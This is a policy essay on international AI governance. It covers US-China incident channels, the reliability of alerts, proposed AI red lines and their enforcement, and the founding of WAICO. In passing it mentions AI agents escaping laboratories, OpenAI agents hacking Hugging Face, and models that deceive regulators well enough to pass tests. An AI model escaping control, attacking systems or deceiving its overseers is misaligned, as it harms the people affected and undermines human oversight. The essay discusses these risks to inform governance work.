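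A direct line also helps only if someone answers. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks they could do this without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that both are vulnerable.

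Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, raised the further problem that companies are not involved. A developer will often be the first to know that its model has escaped, and a government cannot warn others until it knows too. Each country would therefore need its own rules requiring developers to report incidents quickly, including at night and before they fully understand the cause.

### Helping a competitor

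On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. China called the accusation "groundless". If the accusation is true, critics can reasonably expect Chinese companies to use anything else they learn from American developers.

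But ending the safety talks would not stop distillation, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. The accusation is a better reason to withhold particular information, such as how American companies detect distillation, than to refuse to discuss incidents. The governments seem to have kept the safety talks separate from such disputes. According to the *虎嗅网* column, the US trade representative said that chip export controls were not on the agenda, and China attended the talks despite the accusation.

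American and Chinese scientists already share a great deal of research. Bucknall and colleagues report that they work together more than scientists from any other two countries, and that China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Discussing general methods in a government dialogue would probably add little to what Chinese researchers can learn through this collaboration, but sharing unpublished elicitation techniques or tests based on classified knowledge could add more.

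Former US officials argue that the United States also learns from the talks. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said the talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. Chow quotes her as adding that withdrawing would make it harder to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities.

This fairly answers the claim that only China would benefit, though Chinese officials can learn from the Americans in the same way. Which side learns more depends on what each delegation is willing to discuss. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities could also make Chinese officials more cautious, since a government that uses safety talks mainly to gather intelligence will probably hear less about accidents.

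### False and strategic reports

A rival might use the channel to mislead others. It could invent an incident to persuade a competitor to take a model offline, blame a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, or stay silent about a real accident.

False alarms could make a rival's alerts much less reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given month that an incident in the rival's country threatens the other country. The rival reports 80 percent of these incidents and sends a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. An alert then has a 64 percent chance of being genuine, or 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045). If the rival sends false alarms in 20 percent of the months without an incident, that chance falls to 31 percent.

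The receiver can recover much of the lost confidence if it can check part of the alert. An alert might list the machines an agent used, so that the receiver could search its own networks for traces of them. If the search confirms 90 percent of real incidents and wrongly confirms 10 percent of invented ones, a confirmed alert has an 80 percent chance of being genuine, even when it comes from the rival that often lies. The channel should therefore carry technical evidence as well as messages between officials.

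The absence of an alert is harder to check. With the original numbers, a month without an alert lowers the chance of an incident from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the rival reports only a fifth of real incidents, the chance falls only to 9 percent. A government should therefore not treat a lack of alerts as a reason to relax its own monitoring.

False alarms also harm the sender, because the other side will respond more slowly when the sender really needs help. Both governments therefore have some reason to be honest about incidents they cannot contain alone, but less reason to report an embarrassing accident they think they can hide.

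### Which exchanges need an institution?

Urgent warnings between the United States and China need only a channel between the two governments. Adding other members would not make the channel faster, and a consensus rule could delay its procedures. But a bilateral channel does not ensure that anyone warns the rest of the world. An AI agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory could attack a hospital in Kenya as easily as one in either country, so a wider body would be useful for passing on alerts and agreeing on what counts as an incident.

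China presents its AI talks with the United States as compatible with wider cooperation. *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says it is willing to continue them but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

Governments can publish general evaluation methods without an institution or a channel. An institution becomes useful when governments want comparable results. For a score from Tokyo to mean the same as one from Nairobi or Beijing, testers have to agree on procedures, run the same tests and revise them as models change. The United States and China could do some of this together, but the Network's other members would then have to make their own arrangements with China or rely on the United States to report what it had learned.

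Sharing sensitive evaluation results, details of unfixed vulnerabilities and early access to models depends on trust between particular governments and companies. An institution could provide secure facilities for these exchanges, but membership alone would not make a company willing to give a rival access to an unreleased model. China could take part in the Network's tests of published models without receiving such information or early access, provided the members agreed beforehand that belonging to the Network did not entitle it to join every test.

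## Can red lines on AI hold with the rival's agreement, or without it?

A red line is an AI capability or use that states agree not to develop or allow. The United States and China have accepted two limits in general terms. Both say humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and American officials say both also want humans involved in military decisions. Neither limit has a penalty or a test for a breach. A red line on what rivals build for themselves will probably hold only if both accept it and can detect a breach quickly. Threats can support such a line, but without an agreement they give the other state reasons to hurry and to hide its work.

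### What makes a line usable

A usable red line needs a definition that both sides read the same way, a way to tell whether someone has crossed it, and a consequence if they have. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually had all three. The number was clear, the two sides agreed on how to measure explosions, and each knew that if it cheated, the other could resume larger tests.

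Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines for AI at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The table lists the red lines from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the main difficulty in defining each one and a possible test for it.

| Proposed line | What is unclear | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
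| No copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Whether a general instruction counts as approval | Trials of self-copying, and records of who authorised each training run |
| No undue increase in its own power | What is "undue" | None that both sides would obviously accept |
| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | How much help is "substantial" | Comparing what people can do with and without the model |
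| No ability to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | How much damage is "serious" | Trials on simulated networks, and investigation of real attacks |
| No consistent deception of designers or regulators about the other four | How often is "consistent" | Very difficult, since a model that deceives well may also pass the test |

Four of the five lines depend on a word of degree, so two governments could apply them honestly and still disagree. The line on self-improvement has a different weakness. A company that tells its AI agents to design the next model has arguably approved the work, however fast it goes, yet the speed may be the main danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's main AI standards body, which wrote in September 2026 that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement. Governments worried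 about this trend would need to limit how much research AI systems do, or how quickly they do it.

Numbers could replace some of the vague words in red lines. For example, a red line on weapons could bar the release of any model that more than doubles the share of untrained people who complete a set of laboratory planning tasks. The threshold would be arbitrary, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was, but both sides would know where it lay. A technical body could revise it as models changed, preferably without requiring consensus.

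The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows what happens when governments haven't agreed on the consequences of crossing a red line. The hack was close to what the scientists wanted to rule out, though whether it crossed their line depends on how serious the losses were. In September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026), but no government had agreed to a specific response to such an attack.

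The scientists proposed that governments register large training runs and adopt common standards, and that a country whose rules failed an international audit lose access to global markets. A later text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. These measures could work against companies with foreign customers, but they would do little to restrain a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

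Senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists presented the red lines to them in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI. This is an encouraging but weak sign, because the officials did not have to commit to anything.

### The demand for an agreement by the end of 2026

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two leading figures in China's AI safety institute. The idea therefore has support in both China and the United States,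 though these signatories cannot commit their governments.

The call doesn't specify any red lines and leaves the choice to negotiators, though its organisers separately list examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately. This probably made signatures easier to collect, but people who want red lines may still disagree about each one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) identifies seven areas of concern from expert discussions, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but the participants did not fully agree on specific lines.

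Governments had not met the demand by early December 2026 and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers' own timetable was more modest than the call. They hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the Indian AI summit in February and define clearer ones at the UN dialogue in July, and that the General Assembly or a group of ministers would start negotiating a treaty by December.

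The July dialogue brought all 193 UN members together, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts who discussed it afterwards found it abstract. The dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, and it has no mandate beyond that session. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they do, they will finish well after the call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

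In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Most governments can accept this principle, but the harder work of deciding what would violate it remains.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

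In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that Xi said so publicly. This red line is fairly clear because it concerns a single decision, although AI could influence that decision by interpreting radar data or recommending a response. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed the AI's advice or simply followed it. The leaders set up no inspections and named no penalty for violations.

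The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and less clear. In an interview that AsiaOne quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in several ways, saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A broad reading of the pledge would cover a drone that selects its own target, but a narrow one might require only that a human order the operation in which the drone flies.

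In Xinhua's report, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but the report doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. China may well accept Bessent's version, since Xi's words are broad enough to include it. But if a dispute arose over autonomous drones, China could deny having promised anything about them without contradicting its own published account.

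At the regional summit in Shenzhen that day, Trump also opposed global rules that might "control or stifle" AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). These positions are compatible if he objects to international regulation but not to promises between leaders. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him telling the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and China were holding talks on guardrails that same week.

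Trump's position leaves room for bilateral red lines, but it conflicts with the enforcement that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest: a binding treaty, national regulators with the power to license advanced systems, and an international body to verify compliance.

Russia does not appear to have joined the understanding on military AI, although Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen that day for a summit with Trump and Xi. The three leaders issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other main subjects as fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of officials from international courts. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

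### Enforcement with the rival inside

Two rivals can enforce a red line between themselves through reciprocity. Each respects the line as long as the other does, and if one crosses it, the other is free to cross it too. Whether this works depends on how long a breach stays hidden and how much each government cares about the future.

Suppose each side gains 4 points a year while both respect the red line. A side that secretly crosses it gains 10 points a year until the other finds out, when the agreement collapses and neither side gains anything more. Suppose also that a patient government values each year's gains at 80 percent of the previous year's, and an impatient one at 50 percent.

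| Choice | Value to a patient government | Value to an impatient government |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the line indefinitely | 20 | 8 |
| Cross it, discovered after one year | 10 | 10 |
| Cross it, discovered after two years | 18 | 15 |
| Cross it, discovered after three years | 24.4 | 17.5 |

The patient government respects the red line if its rival would discover a breach within two years, but not if discovery would take three. The impatient government crosses it even if discovery would take only one year. A government that expects the AI race to end within a few years will behave like the impatient one, because it sees little future cooperation to lose. Reciprocity is also unlikely to deter a state that believes a single breach would give it a permanent lead.

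For some red lines, the threat to respond in kind is hard to believe. If China built a system that could copy itself without permission, the United States would not make itself safer by building another. A better response would be to suspend something else that China values, such as a trade concession or access to chips. Membership in a wider agreement can help by giving each side more benefits to lose.

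A state can also respond to a breach without abandoning the agreement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty limiting missile defences. The United States objected for years and linked the radar to further arms control, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. By contrast, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, failed to bring it back into compliance, and withdrew in 2019. The threat to withdraw therefore works only if the other side still wants the agreement.

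Reputation adds some pressure, since a government that breaks one promise will find it harder to make the next. But this only works if others can recognise the breach. If Bessent and Xi have different ideas of what they agreed on in Shenzhen, either country could do something the other considers a violation and sincerely deny having broken its word.

### Enforcement with the rival outside

If a rival hasn't accepted a red line, other states can try to impose it by withholding something the rival needs. Advanced chips are the obvious choice, but a penalty changes behaviour only if the rival can avoid it by complying. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, and the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The United States has not offered to lift them if China keeps a red line. Washington would have to offer China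 some chips for keeping the line before it could use the threat of withholding them to enforce it.

The value of that offer is uncertain. According to AsiaOne, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, better chips would still be a strong incentive, though a weaker one as Chinese chips improve.

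Denying market access has similar limits. It could discipline a company that depends on foreign sales, and Aguirre wants every country to exclude developers that fail basic safety requirements. But a large state can retaliate, and may accept commercial losses for a military project. American sanctions rarely stopped nuclear weapons programmes that were under way, and China and the United States both already have large AI programmes.

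Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher form of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI, so each would sabotage a rival project that seemed about to succeed. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb it as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think states are already roughly in this position and should make it more stable, for example by making their likely responses clear and building data centres away from cities.

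This deterrent doesn't require the rival's signature, but both sides still need to know where the line is. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack, which is usually obvious, whereas sabotage would have to come before a project succeeded, when a dangerous training run might look much like an ordinary one. A state that struck too early could start a war over a commercial model, but if it waited for certainty it might be too late. Damaging a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it.

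Threats can also speed up the race. A state that expects sabotage has reason to disperse its computing, move it underground and finish before the other side is ready to strike. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme, but Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Force can stop a project, but it may only lead a capable and determined state to hide its work better.

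A second hypothetical example shows why a threat of sabotage must come with a promise to hold back. Suppose crossing the line is worth 10 points to a state if it succeeds and −5 if sabotage stops it, while holding back is worth 0. The state will cross only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above one in three. Now suppose it believes its rival will cross the line anyway, which would leave it with −6 if it held back. It will then cross whatever the chance of sabotage, because even a failed attempt is better than holding back. The threat can deter the state only if it believes its rival will hold back too.

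An agreement with some form of verification can supply that assurance, so deterrence works better with an agreement than alone. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, but that approach offers China no such assurance. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion about their own laboratories.

### A state's own systems and those of third parties

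Rivals have stronger reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists than to limit their own military systems. A state that gives up an autonomous weapon may lose a battle to a rival that kept one. If a state instead refuses to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it loses some customers or influence but protects its own population as well as everyone else's. It would have reason to refuse even if its rival published such a model, although one published model could undo much of the benefit for both.

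Breaches of such a line are also easier to detect, at least when a developer publishes the model, because anyone can download and test it without visiting a data centre. Secret sales to an allied government are harder to detect, and rivals have less of a shared interest in preventing them. Russia and China both accepted the nuclear suppliers' rules but found exceptions for favoured customers.

A shared interest in stopping terrorists doesn't guarantee that the United States and China will agree on what to restrict. A ban on publishing models with strong hacking skills would affect Chinese companies most, because they lead in open-weight models. Bessent said people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. China might see a proposed ban as a way to protect American companies, particularly if the United States chose the test for hacking skills.

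Limits on systems that might escape human control fall in between. They restrict what a state builds for itself, but an escape could harm that state first. MIRI quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", and a government that believed the danger was serious would have its own reasons for caution. But the same system might bring a large advantage if it stayed under control. Two governments that agreed about the danger could still differ on whether their own engineers could manage it, and a line would hold only as long as neither became too confident.

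### Do rivals sign only what costs them nothing?

The record on AI so far mostly supports the claim that rivals accept only red lines that don't require them to give anything up. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, but the United States had already committed to this in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China had planned to do otherwise. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted a nonbinding recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but surveillance with AI has continued in China and elsewhere.

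The Shenzhen understanding could require the two governments to give up more, depending on how they interpret it. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the United States applied the pledge to every use of force, it might have to give up weapons that the directive allows. If the pledge covered only the decision to begin a major operation, commanders in both countries probably wouldn't notice it.

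The claim is false of arms control in general. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia held most of them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also required each superpower to destroy missiles it had already deployed and to let the other's inspectors watch.

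The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The convention had no inspections, so the Soviet government gave up very little by signing. The chemical and missile treaties suggest that rivals will accept demanding limits when each can check that the other is complying.

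Promises that require little at first can still be useful if they become more demanding later. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is easy to keep while commanders distrust AI, but might be harder to keep if AI became faster and more reliable than they are. By the American account, the two governments also extended the principle from nuclear weapons to other military decisions in two years, under a different US president. The next step would be a red line that required one of them to stop something it was already doing. Neither has yet publicly accepted such a line for AI.

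## Does leaving out a rival cost a body its legitimacy?

Leaving out a rival can reduce a body's legitimacy somewhat, though probably less than supporters of inclusion assume. Countries outside the export control groups resented having no say, even when a rival of the United States was a member. Many still copied the groups' rules. An excluded power can also build a competing institution, and China founded one for AI in July 2026.

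A body has legitimacy to the extent that governments think it has a right to make rules, and so follow them without being threatened or paid. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from having a say in the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Suppose ten governments publish a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Brazil might adopt the test because it works well, or reject it because no Brazilian helped write it.

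Legitimacy matters most to a body that cannot compel outsiders. Few countries can train frontier models, but many will decide which models their hospitals and ministries use, whether to host data centres, and whether their customs officers look for smuggled chips. The Network has ten members and no power over other countries, so it can influence these decisions only if other governments respect its work.

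### The complaint against the supplier groups

Many non-members have long described the export control groups as cartels in which a few rich suppliers decide who may buy advanced technology. The complaint rests partly on treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and its members promise to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons contain similar promises. Iran and other developing countries argue that once a state has given up these weapons, a group it had no part in should not deny it technology. Suppliers reply that the right depends on not seeking weapons, and that no treaty obliges them to approve a particular sale.

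In December 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, sponsoring a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution urged governments to lift restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against. The 78 supporters were about two-fifths of the UN's members, so many states shared the grievance, but most did not endorse it.

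Developing countries called the Nuclear Suppliers Group a cartel even though the Soviet Union had helped to found it and China had by then belonged to it for 17 years. Admitting a rival therefore does little for the states still outside. If the Network admitted China, Nigeria and Bangladesh would have no more say in its work than they do now.

Despite the complaint, a growing number of non-members voluntarily follow the groups' guidelines and adopt their control lists, Brockmann (2019) reports in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*. One reason is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004. It requires every state to have adequate export controls, particularly to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Copying a list that experts have already written saves a government a great deal of work. After 2004, according to Brockmann, the groups began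 to present their work partly as a public good that helped states meet the resolution's requirements.

The copying suggests that a closed group can earn output legitimacy, but a government might also copy a list to keep its access to American technology, without accepting the group's right to write it. China uses parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists while complaining that the arrangement is not inclusive.

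Resolution 1540 also shows what a rival's consent can add. The Security Council could make export controls compulsory for every state only because China and Russia, which both have vetoes, voted in favour. None of the supplier groups had that authority.

### The founding of WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania,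 Togo and Vietnam.

The agreement commits WAICO to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Under Article 2, the organisation's purposes include making AI available to everyone and expanding international cooperation (Magliveras, 2026).

Most of the planned work is about access to AI rather than its dangers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills and services, matching countries that need the technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds the harmonisation of technical standards. Standards could become the most contentious part of the work, because they can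 favour companies whose products already meet them.

Under WAICO's agreement, any state can join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so the United States could attend without joining. In early August, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC. By early December, there were no public reports that it had started a programme or adopted a standard.

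SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share is closer to 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. China is also the only signatory with developers near the frontier, so an agreement among the members to limit frontier AI would restrain almost no companies except Chinese ones.

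The United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and Australia did not sign. Neither did India, although its fellow early members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, did. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, suggests reasons for several of these absences. The Trump administration opposes regulating AI, the EU already has an AI law, and India may object to Pakistan's membership and its military ties with China. Hárs also notes that only 10 of 55 African states signed at first, fewer than China's influence on the continent would suggest.

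These are inferences, since Hárs does not cite statements from the governments concerned. He also thinks that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to sign because they owe China for large infrastructure projects. That may be part of the explanation, but Kenya is also the only state that belongs to both WAICO and the Network, and it may want a voice in each. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is based on human rights and democracy, in September 2024 (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and has since signed the WAICO agreement too. Smaller states do not seem to think they have to choose a side.

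### Entry tests and agendas

Besides sorting fifteen AI governance instruments by their entry rules, Guey and colleagues used public documents to score how much each founding text emphasised certain principles. They wrote in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they scored WAICO's proposed design. Each principle received 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and they combined five of the scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

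A text that strongly emphasised only rights and safety would score −2, and one that strongly emphasised only the other three principles would score +3. The table gives the results for nine of the fifteen.

| Instrument | Who can join | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that share its values | −1.5 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States that share its values | −1.5 |
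| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 |
| The Network | States that share its values | −1.0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | +1.5 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 |

All four bodies that select members by shared values put more weight on rights and safety, while none of the four open to every state does. Guey and colleagues also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments made development central to its agenda, while six of the other seven did. They conclude that WAICO would fill a gap as the only standing organisation that is open to all states, has no test of values and is devoted mainly to development.

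The gap may be narrower than the analysis suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and scores above zero, so WAICO looks unique partly because the analysis treats a score of +1.0 as near the centre. The index also treats safety and development as opposing priorities. A body that took both very seriously would score about the same as one that took neither seriously, although poor countries might reasonably want both.

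There are other reasons for caution. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, the hub of China's AI safety institute. The team chose 15 prominent cases from more than a hundred and did not test whether other people would code the documents the same way. They also had to code WAICO from a founding statement, and such statements tend to be broader and vaguer than negotiated treaties.

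They predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political condition on entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. All three predictions have held so far, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations. But the predictions were fairly safe, because China had already described WAICO as open to all and aimed at developing countries, and the press had reported which regions the invited states came from.

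### Would China have founded WAICO anyway?

Some evidence suggests that WAICO was a response to exclusion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in its comparison of the American and Chinese AI plans of 2025 that China's image as a champion of multilateralism had taken shape in direct opposition to US export controls. China also has a record of building new institutions where it cannot gain enough influence in existing ones. Hárs notes that China worked within the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, but created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in international finance, where Western governments would not give up their leading positions.

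Guey and colleagues also interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", political scientists' term for dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge the rules of an old one. However, they think the evidence best fits a description of WAICO as a forum where developing countries can agree on a common position to take elsewhere.

The timing makes it unlikely that exclusion from the Network was the main reason China created WAICO. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit and a year before the Network first met. SESEC traces WAICO's main principles to that initiative, and Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of it, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China has also set up a World Data Organization in Beijing, so it has been creating institutions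 in fields other than AI. American chip controls are a more plausible cause because they began in 2022, but a seat in the Network would not have lifted them.

China's stated purpose also differs from the Network's. In June 2026 its government described WAICO as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Network compares methods for testing models, so even full membership would not have given China a way to offer training and technology to dozens of governments. China would probably have founded something like WAICO anyway. Its exclusion may still have made the project easier to promote, because Chinese diplomats could point to a Western club that most of the invited countries could not join either.

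### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations is the obvious alternative to both clubs, since China and the United States already belong. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all governments can discuss policy.

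The American attitude to the UN's work on AI has changed with the administration. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. That July China sponsored one on helping countries build AI capacity, and each country supported the other's resolution. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against them with Paraguay and called the panel an overreach. The country with the strongest AI developers has rejected a body it was free to help shape, so open membership does not ensure that the states that matter most will cooperate.

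The United States still belongs to the Network and holds bilateral talks with China, so it has not withdrawn from international work on AI altogether. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which analyzes the two countries' 2025 plans, describes an American approach built on private companies and alliances among democracies. Under that approach, the objection to the UN bodies is mainly about who should have authority over AI, so changing their membership would not resolve it.

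### Does every state need a seat?

At the Shanghai conference that followed WAICO's signing, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The argument is strongest for states that will never build a frontier model. Without a seat, they would have no say in what precautions developers take, even though an escaped AI agent could attack their ports or hospitals. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) adds the practical point that no single country's rules can contain risks that cross borders. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and its report favours a UN-centred system, as China does. But a Cambridge researcher co-led the work, and the argument does not depend on who makes it.

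Opponents reply that bodies open to everyone agree on very little. The General Assembly adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI without a vote, and neither required any developer to stop doing anything. Such limited agreement is a good reason not to negotiate detailed limits among 193 governments. It is a weaker reason not to give them a scientific panel, because experts serving in a personal capacity can publish findings that governments would never have agreed on.

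The critics also object that a seat can lend standing to governments that misuse AI. Iran, which has used facial recognition to enforce its dress code for women, was able to sign the WAICO agreement because there was no test of conduct. Myanmar's military rulers signed too. Hárs observes that China's statements about WAICO mentioned the safe use of AI but not human rights. If such an organisation endorsed a standard for surveillance systems, those governments could cite that endorsement as international approval.

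Whether admitting a government implies approval of its conduct depends on what the members do together. A body that certifies responsible uses of AI gives its members a kind of endorsement, but one that exchanges warnings about escaped agents does not. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union without approving of how it treated dissidents. Excluding a rival also doesn't guarantee that the members behave well, since governments often choose friendly partners and overlook their faults.

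Tasks also differ in how much support they need. The United States and China could agree to slow the training of their most capable models without consulting other countries, because few others could soon undermine the agreement. A rule against hosting copies of a dangerous open-weight model would need the help of regulators in dozens of countries, who would be more likely to enforce a rule they had helped to write. Test methods fall between these cases, because governments may copy a good one regardless of who designed it, as they did with the control lists.

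Competition between institutions could make even test methods harder to spread. If WAICO's safety standards differ from the Network's, a developer might have to pass one set of tests to sell a model in Jakarta and another to sell it in Tokyo. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's members will shape its standards together or adopt Chinese ones. Kenya would face the conflict first, because its officials would have helped write both sets of standards.

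## What membership designs lie between open and closed?

A body can give a rival some of the rights of membership, admit it later if it meets set conditions, or deal with it through a separate institution. Researchers have proposed all three for AI. Most of these designs would let China share in some of the work, but few would get it to promise to limit frontier training. Rules on voting and suspension can matter as much as rules on entry. A different voting rule, for example, would probably have prevented the Wassenaar Arrangement's deadlock over new controls.

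### Tiers and adherents

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership shortly before the Network first met in November 2024. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Countries with established institutes would be core members, who would vote, lead working groups and see everything the members shared. Countries that had only begun work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers, which might include companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects.

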